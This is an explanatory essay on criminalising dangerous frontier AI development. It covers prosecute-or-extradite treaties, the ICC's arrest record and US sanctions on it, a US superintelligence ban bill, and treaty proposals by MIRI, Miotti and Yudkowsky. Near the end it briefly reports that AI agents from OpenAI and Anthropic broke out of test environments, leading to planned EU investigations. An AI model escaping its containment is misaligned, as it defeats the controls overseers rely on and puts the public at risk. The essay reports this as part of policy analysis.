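Oddly, a government that moved its most dangerous AI work into a state laboratory would give the staff there more protection than staff at a private company have.

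A treaty could remove functional immunity between its members. In 1999 British judges held that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, could not claim immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the Convention against Torture. The convention's duty to prosecute official torturers would have made little sense if they were all immune.

### Whom national courts convict

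In 2025 national authorities had more than 160 cases of international crimes committed abroad under investigation or in court, according to TRIAL International. They opened or revealed 34 new cases and secured 23 convictions, at trial or on appeal. The totals include cases in which the suspect or victim was a national of the prosecuting country, so not all the cases relied on universal jurisdiction.

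Most of the people convicted were fighters, militia members or minor officials, such as former members of Islamic State and a Syrian doctor who received a life sentence in Germany. A French court sentenced a more senior defendant, the former Congolese minister and rebel leader Roger Lumbala, to 30 years. TRIAL International concludes that these cases have rarely held the most powerful people to account, including political leaders, members of Western armies and business figures.

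Prosecutors can open cases against powerful people. Türkiye issued warrants in 2025 for Benjamin Netanyahu and 36 other senior Israelis, and an Argentine court ordered an investigation into Chinese officials over the treatment of the Uyghurs, but neither country has the suspects in custody.

Business people and companies made up 35 of at least 338 suspects. France has tried the cement company Lafarge for financing terrorism in Syria and, at the end of 2025, was still investigating it for complicity in crimes against humanity. French judges dismissed a case against several clothing companies over Uyghur forced labour.

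AI developers would resemble the defendants whom national courts seldom manage to try, because they are wealthy, their governments value their work, and they don't need to seek refuge in the countries that might prosecute them. A country that wanted to try them would need help from the states where they live, and only a treaty could oblige those states to give it.

### A treaty to prosecute or extradite

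An AI treaty of this kind would give each member several duties:

- to make the same conduct a crime under its own law, such as training above an agreed limit without approval
- to cover training on its territory and training by its nationals anywhere
- to claim power over any suspect found on its territory, whatever their nationality and wherever the training took place
- to extradite that suspect or send the case to its own prosecutors
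- to refuse claims of functional immunity by officials of other members

Suppose a British researcher carried out an illegal training run in Abu Dhabi and then flew to Tokyo. If Japan and Britain were both members of the treaty, Japan would have to open a case against the researcher or extradite them to Britain. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the treaty would meet that condition by requiring every member to adopt the same offence.

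Members sometimes ignore the duty to prosecute or extradite. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. Belgium requested his extradition in 2005 and later sued Senegal for neither extraditing nor trying him. In 2012 the International Court of Justice told Senegal to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016, more than 25 years after he fled. The International Court of Justice also held that the duty covered only torture committed after Senegal joined the convention in 1987, so an AI treaty with the same terms would not oblige members to prosecute training runs that took place before they joined.

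The planned convention on crimes against humanity is a current model. The International Law Commission's 2019 draft would require states to prevent these crimes and to prosecute or extradite suspects, and it asks states to make companies liable where their national law allows. It would not cover AI developers, because it uses the Rome Statute's definition of the crimes. Human Rights Watch lists preparatory meetings in January 2026 and April 2027 and three-week conference sessions in 2028 and 2029, so states could adopt the treaty as soon as 2029.

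That would be about fifteen years after the Commission took up the subject. Human Rights Watch blames some of the delay on a UN committee's practice of acting only by consensus, which let a small group of states block progress for years. The 2028–29 conference will be able to make decisions by vote.

Hijacking shows that states can move much faster. After a wave of hijackings in the late 1960s, they adopted a treaty against it in December 1970, and it took effect the following October. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined in 1971, during the Cold War, and China joined in 1980. Hijacking was easy to define, no government depended on it, and every country with an airline was a possible victim. An AI crime based on a training limit could be almost as easy to define, and everyone is a possible victim of an AI catastrophe. But nobody had to give up a profitable industry to ban hijacking,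 and many governments want frontier AI.

A country outside the treaty might still object if a member arrested its nationals. The United States would be in a weak position to object, because its own courts have heard similar cases. They convicted the hijacker Fawaz Yunis under a treaty that Lebanon had not joined, and tried Correa for torture committed years before The Gambia ratified the Convention against Torture.

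### Prison terms at home

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would for the first time make American AI developers liable to prison for the development itself. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, defined as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

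The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the ceiling in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for people who try to break or get around the bans, and compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The pause would be easier to enforce than the ban on superintelligence, because lawyers could argue for months over whether a model beats people in "most domains".

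Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several current employees of AI companies support it (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

Other measures use fines, including the EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on large AI developers. A 2025 US Senate bill would fine developers $1 million a day for deploying advanced systems without complying with a federal evaluation programme, according to the magazine Reason (2025). Britain has come closer to punishing the making of a model, with a 2025 government bill that set a maximum of five years in prison for making AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children. Like the ban on chemical weapons, that offence depends on the maker's purpose, so it would rarely apply to AI companies.

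A later Congress could repeal a law like the Sanders bill. But while it lasted, it would apply to the people who build most of the strongest models, few of whom the Court could try. If China passed a matching law, the two countries would have done most of what a treaty would require of them.

### Conflicting prosecutions and political ones

If every member could try every suspect, several might charge the same person. Human rights law forbids a second trial for the same offence within one country, but usually does not stop another country from holding its own. National courts already struggle to decide which of them should act. An Argentine prosecutor turned away the Uyghur complaint because of reports of a similar one in Türkiye, and a higher court later overruled that decision. In October 2025 another Argentine judge dismissed a case against Colombia's former president Álvaro Uribe because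 the International Criminal Court had already closed its examination of Colombia. The victims have appealed.

An AI treaty could give priority to prosecute to the country where the training took place, which would have the records and witnesses. It would need an exception for sham trials, since that country might have licensed or paid for the training.

The more serious danger is that governments would use the crime against their rivals' engineers. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud. China detained two Canadians within days and released them in September 2021, just after Meng was freed. TRIAL International reports that in 2025 a Russian court sentenced nine officials of the International Criminal Court, including its prosecutor, to prison in their absence,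 in apparent retaliation for the warrants against Putin and other Russians.

Engineers would be especially exposed because they know secrets that a rival government wants. That government could arrest them to question them or to slow down a competitor. The treaty could guard against this by allowing charges only after its inspectors had certified a breach. If inspectors from both the United States and China had to agree, neither country could easily invent a case against the other's staff, but either could block a genuine one.

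Smaller countries might not dare to use this power. A 1993 law let Belgian courts try war crimes committed anywhere, by anyone. After victims and activists filed complaints against Ariel Sharon, George H. W. Bush and the American general Tommy Franks, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, threatened in June 2003 to block money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels. Belgium replaced the law that August and now generally requires cases to have a link to Belgium. Spain narrowed its own law in 2014, after a Spanish judge sought the arrest of China's former president Jiang Zemin over Tibet and China protested. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have therefore each seen a European country narrow such a law after they objected.

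Belgium's retreat was only partial. Its courts still convict people for the genocide in Rwanda, and one conviction, with a 25-year sentence, became final in 2025. The 2003 reform also kept Belgium's power to try foreigners when a treaty obliges it to prosecute, so its courts could try foreigners under an AI treaty that imposed such a duty.

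## Could any such crime be enforced while the leading AI states stay outside the Court?

The International Criminal Court could not enforce an AI crime against developers who stay in the United States or China, because it has no police and neither government would hand them over. A warrant would still make it risky for them to visit the Court's 125 member states, and it might lead some of their staff to leave. A treaty under which the United States and China each punished their own developers would reach far more of the people who build the strongest models.

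Nobody has tried to enforce an AI crime, so most of the evidence comes from the Court's pursuit of politicians and rebel leaders.

### Whom the Court has managed to arrest

The Rome Statute requires members to arrest a wanted person who enters their territory. If a member refuses, the judges can only record the failure and report it, usually to the Assembly. In 2025 about thirty people wanted by the Court were still at large.

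The Court's best-known arrest is that of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines. Prosecutors accuse him of murder as a crime against humanity over killings in his campaign against drugs. Philippine police arrested him at Manila's airport on 11 March 2025, and he was in The Hague the next day. The Philippines had left the Court in 2019, but the Court keeps its power over crimes committed while a country was a member.

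Duterte's arrest depended on politics in the Philippines. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had won the 2022 election with Duterte's daughter as his running mate and had said his government would not cooperate with the Court. By 2025 the two families had fallen out.

The Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but he still holds power and no one has arrested him. That August he stayed away from a summit in South Africa, a member of the Court. In September 2024 he made an official visit to Mongolia, also a member, which received him with an honour guard. The judges found that Mongolia had broken its duty to arrest him, but it faced no further penalty. Tajikistan, another member, hosted him in October 2025 and gave notice a year later that it was withdrawing from the Court.

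Benjamin Netanyahu visited Hungary in April 2025, five months after the Court issued a warrant for him over the war in Gaza. Viktor Orbán's government welcomed him and announced that Hungary would leave the Court. The next government cancelled the withdrawal, so both Netanyahu and Putin could now face arrest there (Sereg, 2026, *Netanjahut és Putyint is letartóztathatják hazánkban, ha teljes jogú tagok maradunk*).

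Governments sometimes let less prominent suspects go too. In January 2025 Italian police arrested Osama Njeem, a Libyan police commander, on the Court's warrant. Italy released him two days later and flew him home on a government aircraft.

An American chief executive wanted for an AI crime would be in a position more like Netanyahu's than Duterte's, protected by a powerful government. That could change if a disaster turned the government against the company, but Washington would then be more likely to hold the trial itself.

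### The American campaign against the Court

The United States has gone from sanctioning individual officials to sanctioning the Court itself. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that on 9 October the US Treasury added the Court to its main sanctions list, which already included more than a dozen people sanctioned over the Court's work, among them its president, Tomoko Akane. One licence lets essential dealings with the Court continue for 180 days, and others cover its information technology, pension plan and detainees.

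According to Quell's *'Piece by piece'* (2026), the sanctions cut the Court off from American banks, American technology companies and the dollar. Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain objected in a joint statement. The European Union could forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions, a step the Dutch foreign minister has called the "nuclear option". MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the Court's judges are suing the US government over the earlier sanctions on them.

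The 180 days end on 7 April 2027. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (Van den Berg, 2026) reports that members planned to use this week's Assembly session in The Hague to discuss how to delay or soften the effects.

Sanctions would especially hamper an AI case because most of the evidence and many of the witnesses would be American. An engineer in San Francisco who gave the prosecutor a company's test results might break US law by providing a service to the Court. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine, citing free speech, stopped the government from punishing two American human rights advocates for helping the prosecutor. That ruling protected only those two people and came before the sanctions on the Court itself.

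Four of the seven states leaving the Court gave notice after the American campaign began in July, most recently Tajikistan, as Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) reports. Chad announced its decision to leave four days after a phone call from an American official. The military governments of Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali, which complained of selective justice, had already given notice in June, as Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) records.

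The next countries the United States pressures could matter more for AI. The State Department told Quell that it would call on nations that "enjoy the benefits of the U.S. security umbrella" to reject the Court. Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea fit that description, and all four are members with AI industries. None has given notice to leave.

### Why Washington and Beijing would not hand anyone over

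The American Service-Members' Protection Act of 2002 forbids American courts and agencies to cooperate with the Court, including by handing over suspects. The law makes an exception for cases against foreigners accused of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. An AI crime is not on that list, so American officials could not use the exception even to help convict a Chinese developer.

The law also lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free soldiers, officials and others working on behalf of the US government or certain allies if the Court detains them. This earned it the nickname "the Hague Invasion Act". The head of an ordinary company would not obviously qualify, but one arrested over a model built under a Pentagon contract might.

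The United States has also persuaded around 100 governments to sign agreements not to surrender Americans to the Court. Under Article 98 of the Rome Statute, the Court may not ask a member for a suspect if handing them over would break such an agreement. Many lawyers think the article protects only people whom a government sent abroad, such as soldiers, so it might not help an engineer on a business trip.

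China needs no special law for its own people, because its extradition law already forbids handing over Chinese citizens.

Even a Security Council referral, which the United States or China could veto, would not guarantee an arrest. After the Council referred Darfur to the Court, the judges issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010. He then visited several member states, including Chad, Kenya, South Africa and Jordan, and none of them arrested him. Sudan's army overthrew him in 2019 but did not send him to The Hague.

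### What a warrant would still cost

The Court cannot hold a trial without the accused, but prosecutors can present their evidence at a public hearing. In September 2025 they set out their case against Joseph Kony, a Ugandan rebel leader who had avoided arrest for twenty years, and in November the judges confirmed the charges in his absence. A chief executive who refused to leave California might face a similar hearing, at which prosecutors could read out internal warnings about a training run. The case would then stop until someone arrested the accused.

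A wanted executive would also have to avoid Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Brazil and most of Europe. Heads of government can travel on state aircraft and choose their route, as Netanyahu did in September 2025 when he flew to New York by a longer route that avoided much of Europe. They may also claim immunity. In November 2024 the French foreign ministry suggested that Netanyahu was immune because Israel is not a member of the Court. The head of a private company could not claim this immunity, so a government would have fewer legal grounds for refusing to arrest one.

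The Court's judges can ask member states to freeze a suspect's property, as they did with Jean-Pierre Bemba's bank accounts and houses. He later sought compensation for the damage to his assets and failed. Most of an American executive's wealth would probably be shares in an American company, and member states could not easily freeze those.

The Court cannot charge companies, but its member states control some of the supplies that AI companies need. Miotti (2026) explains in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that make the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could refuse export licences for machines that would make chips for a company whose managers were wanted by the Court. But no rule of the Court would require it to do so, and the Netherlands is already negotiating with Washington to limit the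 damage from sanctions.

The effects would differ greatly between the people involved in an illegal training run.

| | Head of state | Chief executive | Junior researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a warrant | High if they ordered the run | High | Low, since prosecutors concentrate on leaders |
| Risk of arrest | Very low while in office | Low at home, real in member states | Real in member states if there is a warrant |
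| Main cost | Missed visits and embarrassment | Lost travel, nervous investors and banks | Fewer places to live and work |
| Ability to stop the work | Great | Limited, since the board can appoint a successor | Can refuse to take part |

A national leader loses little from an arrest warrant. Putin and Netanyahu have both stayed in power since the Court issued theirs, and some of their supporters see the charges as an attack on their country.

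A chief executive depends more on outsiders' goodwill. Banks, insurers and business customers might hesitate to deal with a company whose leader could not visit its office in London or Tokyo. But American investors might dismiss a warrant from a court that their own government had placed under sanctions, or even see it as a mark of patriotism.

The threat of prosecution might influence junior researchers most, even though they are the least likely to be charged. Many of those at American laboratories come from the Court's member states, such as Canada, France or Britain, and may want to go home one day. If their country had accepted the crime, the Court could try them for work done anywhere. They can usually find other work, and those who refused to join an illegal training run could cite the law instead of having to win an argument about whether it risked extinction.

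Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, and an AI developer who stayed in America would face almost no chance of punishment. Still, the political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that the Court appeared to deter some governments, and rebel groups that wanted to be seen as legitimate, from killing civilians. AI companies also care about their reputations, but building a powerful model doesn't carry the stigma that massacring civilians carried even before the Court existed.

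The threat of prison may also do little to deter people who are willing to risk extinction. An executive who accepts a 10% chance that everyone will die, including their own family, may not be moved by a much smaller chance of imprisonment. One who expects to control a superintelligence may think no court will be able to punish them. The threat is more likely to work on people who see the catastrophe as remote and worry more about their careers.

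### Borrowing the Court's rules for an AI treaty

Another approach would be to copy the Court's rules without using the Court, as Pearce, a researcher at the Australian National University, argued in 2025. Most proposals for an AI treaty are modelled on arms control, where inspectors mainly deal with governments. Because private companies do most AI development, Pearce thinks treaty drafters should also study the Court, the leading example of an international body that enforces rules against individuals rather than states.

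Pearce worries about what the article calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". A company could do forbidden training in a country that barely enforces the rules, then sell the resulting model in one that enforces them. The second country's regulator can inspect work on its own soil but cannot reasonably review everything the company does abroad. Pearce therefore wants some international oversight of developers, with penalties similar to those in the EU's AI Act.

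Two parts of the Rome Statute would help with enforcement. Complementarity would leave each country to police its own companies first, and drafters would not have to invent a system for deciding who handles which case. Part 9 requires members to help the Court arrest suspects, obtain documents and testimony, and freeze assets. Pearce argues that AI investigations would need such help because a project's chips, engineers and parent company may all be in different countries.

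If the crime were training above a limit, complementarity would be simpler to apply to AI than to massacres, since an inspector could check whether a national regulator had looked at the chip records. But complementarity would not help much against a government that ordered the training run itself, because a state that protects its laboratory from its own courts would also protect it from an international one.

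The Court's cooperation rules, in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, would have the same weaknesses for an AI crime as they have now. Mongolia and Hungary were both bound by them when they let men wanted by the Court leave. Under Article 93, a member may also withhold documents that concern its national security. That exception is tolerable when most of the evidence comes from witnesses and mass graves, but a government could apply it to almost every record of a frontier training run.

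Pearce notes that the Court tries only people, while companies would be the natural targets of AI rules, and that the public may regard exceeding a training limit as far less wicked than genocide. Pearce also calls it "improbable" that states would ever agree to put dangerous AI development before an international criminal court, and assumes from the start that they have somehow agreed on an AI treaty. Pearce recommends studying the Court's political history, including disputes over sovereignty and complaints of bias against particular regions.

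### Leaving punishment to Washington and Beijing

The treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains no international court and no list of penalties for individuals. According to MIRI's *Summary*, each member would create or empower a national agency to enforce the research restrictions and document compliance. The *Summary* cites the enforcement chapter of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as one precedent. Each member's own laws would therefore determine whether a researcher who broke the rules lost their job or went to prison.

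The international part of the system targets governments. A member accused of a breach would have five days to answer. If the Executive Council confirmed the breach, it could order more monitoring, require the member to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions or the use of force. Since the United States and China would each have a veto on the council, either could apparently block a finding against itself. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft commits both countries to using. It could respond by imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty after twelve months' notice.

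This is less impartial than a court, but it would cover the right people, because the police who could arrest a developer in Seattle or Hangzhou would have orders to do so.

The draft also uses incentives. Another of its precedents is the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful research to do after the Cold War. A similar program for AI researchers might do more than the threat of prison to keep them from taking their skills to a country outside the treaty.

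Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a ban on superintelligence that would be enforced in much the same way. Members would stop development at home and respond to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. The proposal does not include trials. Miotti thinks the ban could work because large data centres are visible from space and few companies make advanced chips, but warns that within a few years the necessary equipment could be too small to monitor.

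### Can any law prevent extinction?

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) responds to people who say that a belief in extinction risk must justify attacks on AI companies. He argues that such violence would be useless as well as unlawful. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the company down, the owners would find a replacement. If a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips. Yudkowsky adds that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

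Yudkowsky argues that a ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence trained in Iceland would be as deadly as one trained in California. He wants specialised AI chips gathered in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Under his proposal, states would back the ban with force, ideally so predictably that they never had to use it. If North Korea built a secret data centre and ignored every warning, he thinks other countries should destroy it with conventional weapons.

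This reasoning counts against relying on the International Criminal Court as much as it does against lone attacks. A court that could arrest people only in member states would remove a few executives while the work continued elsewhere. Its convictions would matter only if they deterred developers in every country or helped persuade their governments to join a ban.

Critics who agree about violence doubt that law would do any better. They make several arguments:

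- Powerful states ignore agreements when it suits them. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for written assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later.
- Both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, but many officials think that whoever builds superintelligence first will win.
- Uranium enrichment needs large, distinctive plants. AI developers may learn to train models with fewer chips, or with ordinary processors in many places.
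- A ban that only honest states obeyed would stop the more careful companies first. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and secretly ran a vast weapons programme for years afterwards.

The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still built a bomb, but it didn't test one until about 21 years after joining. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. A similar delay for superintelligence would help a great deal if researchers used the time to learn how to control it.

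The critics' strongest point is about incentives. Yudkowsky would accept that a treaty depends on fear, and compares the AI ban to the nuclear rules on which Washington and Moscow cooperated despite their hostility. He and the critics mostly disagree about whether American and Chinese leaders will come to fear superintelligence as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war. Leaders that afraid will have their own reasons to punish developers at home, but without that fear neither country will let its developers stand trial in The Hague, even if the Rome Statute makes their work a crime.

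### What the threat of prison could damage

Criminalisation could also make AI development more dangerous by giving companies reasons to hide accidents as well as test results. Protecting people who report problems would help, and MIRI's draft includes confidential channels for whistleblowers. A treaty could also keep accident investigations separate from attempts to assign blame, as aviation does. International aviation rules restrict the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside accident investigations, although a national authority can release them if it decides that justice requires it.

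Safety research would suffer if the crime covered work on dangerous models in general. Researchers who test such models need access to them, and several of the leading testers work in London, in a member state of the Court. If Britain accepted the crime, they might stop their work or move to the United States, where the companies whose models they test would carry on. Licensing testers would reduce this problem, but a cautious researcher might still prefer a country where a paperwork mistake could not lead to prosecution by the Court.

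Leaders might also refuse to sign a treaty that could put them or their officials on trial. Combining negotiations with prosecution can be hard, as Uganda found. Its government asked the Court to investigate Kony's rebels, then opened peace talks with them in 2006. Kony wanted the Court's arrest warrants lifted, which only its judges could do, and he never signed the final agreement in 2008. Other things also undermined the talks, and some observers think fear of the Court led the rebels to negotiate.

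An AI treaty would need the signatures of people much more powerful than Kony. When the United States sanctioned the Court, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that President Trump would "never allow the International Criminal Court to prosecute Americans". Linking an AI ban to the Court could lose American support for the ban, and that support matters far more than the Court's help with enforcement. Negotiators could avoid the problem by leaving trials to national courts. They could also apply the crime only to private developers, but that would again favour state laboratories.

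### What binds AI companies now

The rules that bind AI companies today depend on markets and national governments, and none requires an international arrest. In August 2026, The Next Web reported, the European Commission gained the power to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion. The Commission can collect because these companies have customers and property in Europe. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments.

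A company could avoid the fines by leaving the European market, and might do so if it expected to gain enough. The fines also fall on the company, so an executive who approved a reckless training run would not lose their personal freedom.

In the United States, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes its commitments as voluntary. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that broke its commitments would face bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had deceived consumers, but no penalty under the accord itself.

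The US government has stronger tools when it chooses to use them. In 2026, according to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and the company had to disable both. The order required no treaty, trial or proof of anyone's state of mind. But it restricted who could use the models and did not restrict Anthropic from training the next one, and the government can lift such controls whenever it likes.
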